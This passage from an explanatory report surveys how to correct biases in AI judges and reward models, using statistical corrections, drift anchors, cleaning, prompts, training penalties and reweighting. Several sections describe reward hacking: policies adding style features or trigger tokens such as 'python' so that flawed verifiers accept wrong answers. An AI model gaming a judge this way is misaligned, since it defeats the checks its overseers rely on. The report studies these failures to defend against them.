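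Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrated this problem on real exam questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and marked by AI judges. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In the worst case, a correction that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the better model as worse with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could leave the estimate further from the truth than no correction.

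### Which calibration data will do?

Prediction-powered inference is another correction. It measures how far the judge is from people on a labelled sample and applies the difference to the unlabelled texts. Its estimate of the true average is

$$\bar{y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar{y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the average human label in the calibration set, and $\bar{s}_{\text{cal}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{new}}$ are the judge's averages on the calibration set and the new texts. In the version that Fiedler tested, the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ will be small and the estimate will rely mostly on the human labels.

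The two corrections place different requirements on the calibration set. This table shows the results of applying both to the noisy forum, where the true share is 10%, with $\lambda$ set to 1 and samples large enough that chance error is negligible.

| Calibration posts | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, 10% abusive | 15.8% | 15.4% |
| Noisy, 50% abusive | 10.0% | 15.2% |
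| Noisy, 10% abusive | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The error-rate correction works with any mix of abusive and harmless posts because it uses a separate error rate for each. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of positive labels in the calibration set from 30% to 70% while the test set stayed at about 51%. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which calibrates continuous scores, was off by up to 14 points.

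*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the error-rate correction as unbiased when the calibration and test data differ. This holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, as they do when just the mix changes. If typos change the error rates, neither method works without labelled noisy text.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates carry over to kinds of pairs on which they weren't measured. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The correction used a sensitivity of 0.871 and a false positive rate of 0.032, both estimated from 164 labelled pairs. None of these compared two human reviewers, and the paper calls applying the rates to such pairs a "plausible but untested assumption".

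To catch the problem on the noisy forum, people could find 100 harmless posts with typos and run the judge on them. A judge with a 2% false positive rate would flag five or more of these about 5% of the time, while one with an 8% rate would do so about 91% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates separate error rates for texts grouped by the judge's confidence. The same approach could group posts by how many typos they contain.

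Separate estimates require more human labels, and the uncertainty can be large. With 100 abusive and 100 harmless noisy posts for calibration, the corrected estimate would be 10% plus or minus about 5.5 points, however many posts the judge read. By Lee and colleagues' formula, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Labelling 180 harmless posts and 20 abusive ones instead would reduce it to 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which labels are more useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had only 48 calibration items for each of the two conditions it compared, and the interval for its corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

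Neither correction changes the verdict on any post. The forum now has the right total, but the same harmless posts are still flagged. If best-of-n or a training algorithm uses those verdicts, correcting the total won't help.

Gupta and Joshi describe related corrections that adjust the training signal. One version needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. When the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the policy scored 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. The correction failed, even with the true error rate, when the answer key contained the kinds of mistakes the policy made. Nobody seems to have tested it against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

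### Has the judge changed, or the texts?

When a company monitors a chatbot with an AI judge and the average score falls, the chatbot may have got worse, or the judge's provider may have changed the judge model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these causes with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled texts that the current judge repeatedly re-scores along with new ones. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

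The method raises one alarm for the new texts and another for the anchors. If the anchor alarm comes first, or soon enough after the other, the method attributes the change to the judge. In a test where Gemini 3.5 Flash quietly replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge, not the chatbot, in all 60 runs. When the judge got stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In the other ten, falling scores on the new texts presumably set off the new-text alarm too long before the anchor alarm.

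Li also tried the common practice of running a significance test after every new score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing changed, because every additional test is another chance for a random fluctuation to look significant. Li's alarms instead use a statistic that keeps the overall false alarm rate below a chosen limit, no matter how often someone checks it.

Anchors won't detect a shift caused by typos in new texts. If users start typing on their phones and make more typos, and the judge penalizes typos, scores on new texts will move even though neither the judge nor the anchors have changed. The method would wrongly attribute that change to the system under test. Adding misspelled copies of the anchors would at least show how typos affect the judge's scores, and counting typos in the new texts would show whether that effect matters.

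### Cleaning the text first

The most direct remedy for typos is to correct them before the judge reads the text. If the correction makes the misspelled and original versions identical, their scores can differ only by run-to-run noise. This removes both the mean shift and the item-specific shifts, even if their direction is unknown.

Few studies seem to have tested this remedy directly. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used fixed rules to strip formatting and stock phrases from preferred responses. They did this to find which training pairs a reward model judged by appearance, and did not clean the responses given to an already trained judge.

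A fixed rule can safely clean a text by replacing lookalike Cyrillic letters with Latin ones, deleting comments from a program or removing markdown. A language model can fix worse misspellings, but it might also improve the argument, and the experiment with rewritten peer reviews showed that such rewriting can change scores by itself. Cleaning can also remove evidence that the judge needs. If an exam gives marks for spelling, the judge would need the original essay for that criterion but could use the corrected essay for the argument.

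Cleaning should work well when a policy is trained against the judge, provided it removes a feature completely, because the policy gains nothing from bold text that the judge never sees. But the policy can still exploit whatever the cleaner leaves in. If the cleaner only removes markdown, for example, the policy can still add a sentence about how carefully it revised the answer. Testing this would require training one policy with the cleaner and one without it, then using a trusted judge to compare them.

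### Instructions against bias

Developers can also tell an LLM grader to ignore length or style. Soumik tested nine debiasing strategies on five graders and measured how often the graders agreed with the correct choices. Strategy S8 raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and S5 raised it by 7.3 points for Claude. These three gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

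S8 also raised Llama's agreement by 4.5 points, and a third strategy, S1, raised Gemini Flash's by 4.7, but neither gain remained statistically significant after the correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved by less, and their gains could easily be due to chance. Gemini Flash with a combined strategy had the highest agreement overall, at 71.0%. Claude reached 69.5% with the same strategy, at about fifteen times the cost.

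Higher agreement does not prove that a lean has gone. A prompt that made a grader read more carefully could reduce its random mistakes and leave its preference for markdown intact. Researchers would have to measure the style and length scores again with the new prompt. The two essay graders that marked down informal writing had already been told to ignore style, so an instruction alone may not be enough to remove a lean. Soumik's results are also for fixed answers, so they don't show whether a policy would find a way around the prompt during training.

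### Training a judge to ignore the wording

Wu and colleagues trained their reward model with an added penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. If that penalty reached zero, paraphrasing would cause no mean shift and no item-specific shifts, at least on the training texts. They then tested whether the model still preferred the better response after many kinds of edits, most of which it had not seen in training.

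| Task | Ordinary model, original → edited | With the penalty, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the fall in accuracy on all four tasks, but it lowered accuracy on the original texts by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On safety, the new model was on average worse than the ordinary one even on edited text. For chat and reasoning, the penalty looks worthwhile if a judge will often score edited text, but not if nearly all its input resembles the originals.

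Paraphrases were the only kind of edit in the training, and its effect on them varied by task. The accuracy loss after paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4 on chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety, but hardly changed on hard chat (6.6 to 6.4) and grew slightly on reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The loss after other edits shrank on all four tasks, and nearly halved on hard chat, from 17.1 points to 8.9. So the training carried over to other surface changes, even on tasks where it did little for paraphrases. We can't tell from accuracy whether any remaining shifts lean one way.

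Wu and colleagues tested their models under optimization by using them to align a language model. The outputs beat those obtained with an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, a modest advantage even in the best case.

A penalty for inconsistency can't teach a judge what it should respond to, since a judge that gives every text the same score satisfies it perfectly. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, address this with a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of training pair:

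- In a causal pair, a language model improves or damages one real quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- In a neutral pair, two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the label is a tie. Neither answers the question, so the reward model learns not to prefer one for being longer or better formatted.

The tie label works because the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 50% probability only when two scores are equal. The developers don't have to list the surface features in advance, which helps because nobody knows all of them. But they rely on a language model to decide which qualities are real and to change one without changing much else. If that model always wrote longer answers when it made them more accurate, the causal pairs would train the judge to reward length. The neutral pairs, some of which reuse the same answers,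 are meant to counteract this.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by up to 5.4%. Best-of-n selection also improved consistently as the number of candidates grew, including on maths problems and safety prompts. The best-of-n result is better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer with a rare feature that the judge overrates. It is still a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce that feature every time.

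### Reweighting the training data, and overcorrection

Developers can instead keep the same training pairs and change how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues estimate how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's errors on a benchmark, then solve for the weights that should produce the desired change. Liu and colleagues give less weight to pairs that the reward model seems to judge by appearance. They recalculate the weights throughout training and never reduce one below a tenth of its original value.

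Both teams used RM-Bench, which varies how elaborate the right and wrong responses are. A judge that ignored style would be equally accurate whichever response was more elaborate, so the gap in the last column measures a judge's lean.

| Reward model | Right response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
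| Gemma 2 9B, weights from 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, weights from 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, changing weights | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 41.1 |

The weights from three targets removed more than half of the gap, but they mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another, and overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. That isn't a failure, because the ordinary model had judged many of the elaborate right responses correctly for a bad reason. The changing weights raised Qwen's overall accuracy by 4.1 points but left most of its lean in place. The hardest column alone shows gains of 14.2 and 8.7 points, which could suggest that both methods had the same effect.

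Setting separate targets for chat, code and other subjects gave Gemma better overall accuracy on RM-Bench, but lowered its accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points. The weights from three targets lowered it by 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues also found that weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model worked on smaller and larger versions of Gemma, and partly on Llama. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data, not just a quirk of one model.

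A negative gap would mean that the method had overcorrected and the judge now preferred plain responses, which an average can hide. With the weights from three targets, the gap in chat was almost exactly zero, while the gap in code was still about 44 points. Strengthening the intervention until the average reached zero could easily have reversed the preference in chat.

A length fix that treats every judge alike carries the same danger. Suppose a fix lowers every judge's length score by 0.3, where positive scores mean a preference for longer answers. In Soumik's experiment, Llama scored +0.44 and Claude −0.12. The fix would leave Llama with a mild preference for longer answers (+0.14) and give Claude a strong preference for shorter ones (−0.42). Developers need to measure a judge's lean before and after they correct it.

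A judge that is neutral about length may still be wrong, because longer answers are sometimes better. That is why balancing response lengths in the training data backfired on prompts where people preferred the longer response. A better target would be the preference people show when they compare the same pairs.

Neither reweighting study trained a policy with its improved reward models, and Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. The results on fixed pairs do not show whether a policy would exploit the remaining lean.

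### Repairs during training

A more accurate verifier can bring only small gains to the policy trained with it. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based verifier, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers. Yet a policy trained with xVerify improved by only 0.8 points over one trained with the rule-based checker.

Retraining a judge against known exploits can remove the leans that someone has already found, but it may leave others. In another study in the survey, researchers searched for tokens that made a judge accept worthless answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other tokens that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

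Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. When the faulty verifier had caused accuracy to plateau, using the perfect one on every tenth step was enough for accuracy to keep improving, though with a delay. Accuracy had collapsed with the verifier that accepted anything containing "python". Occasional use of the perfect verifier only slowed that collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect verifier on every second step.

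In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger anyway. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier gave every answer full marks. The policy can't learn from equal marks, so it learned almost entirely from the perfect verifier. The perfect verifier was used in only one step in ten, or about 50 steps in a run of 500, which explains the delay.

In the collapsing case, the policy was probably pushed towards fake programs too many times between trusted steps. Trusted checking on half of all steps is a lot, but it was easy in these experiments because a computer can add decimals perfectly. For essays or medical advice, the trusted verifier might have to be a person.
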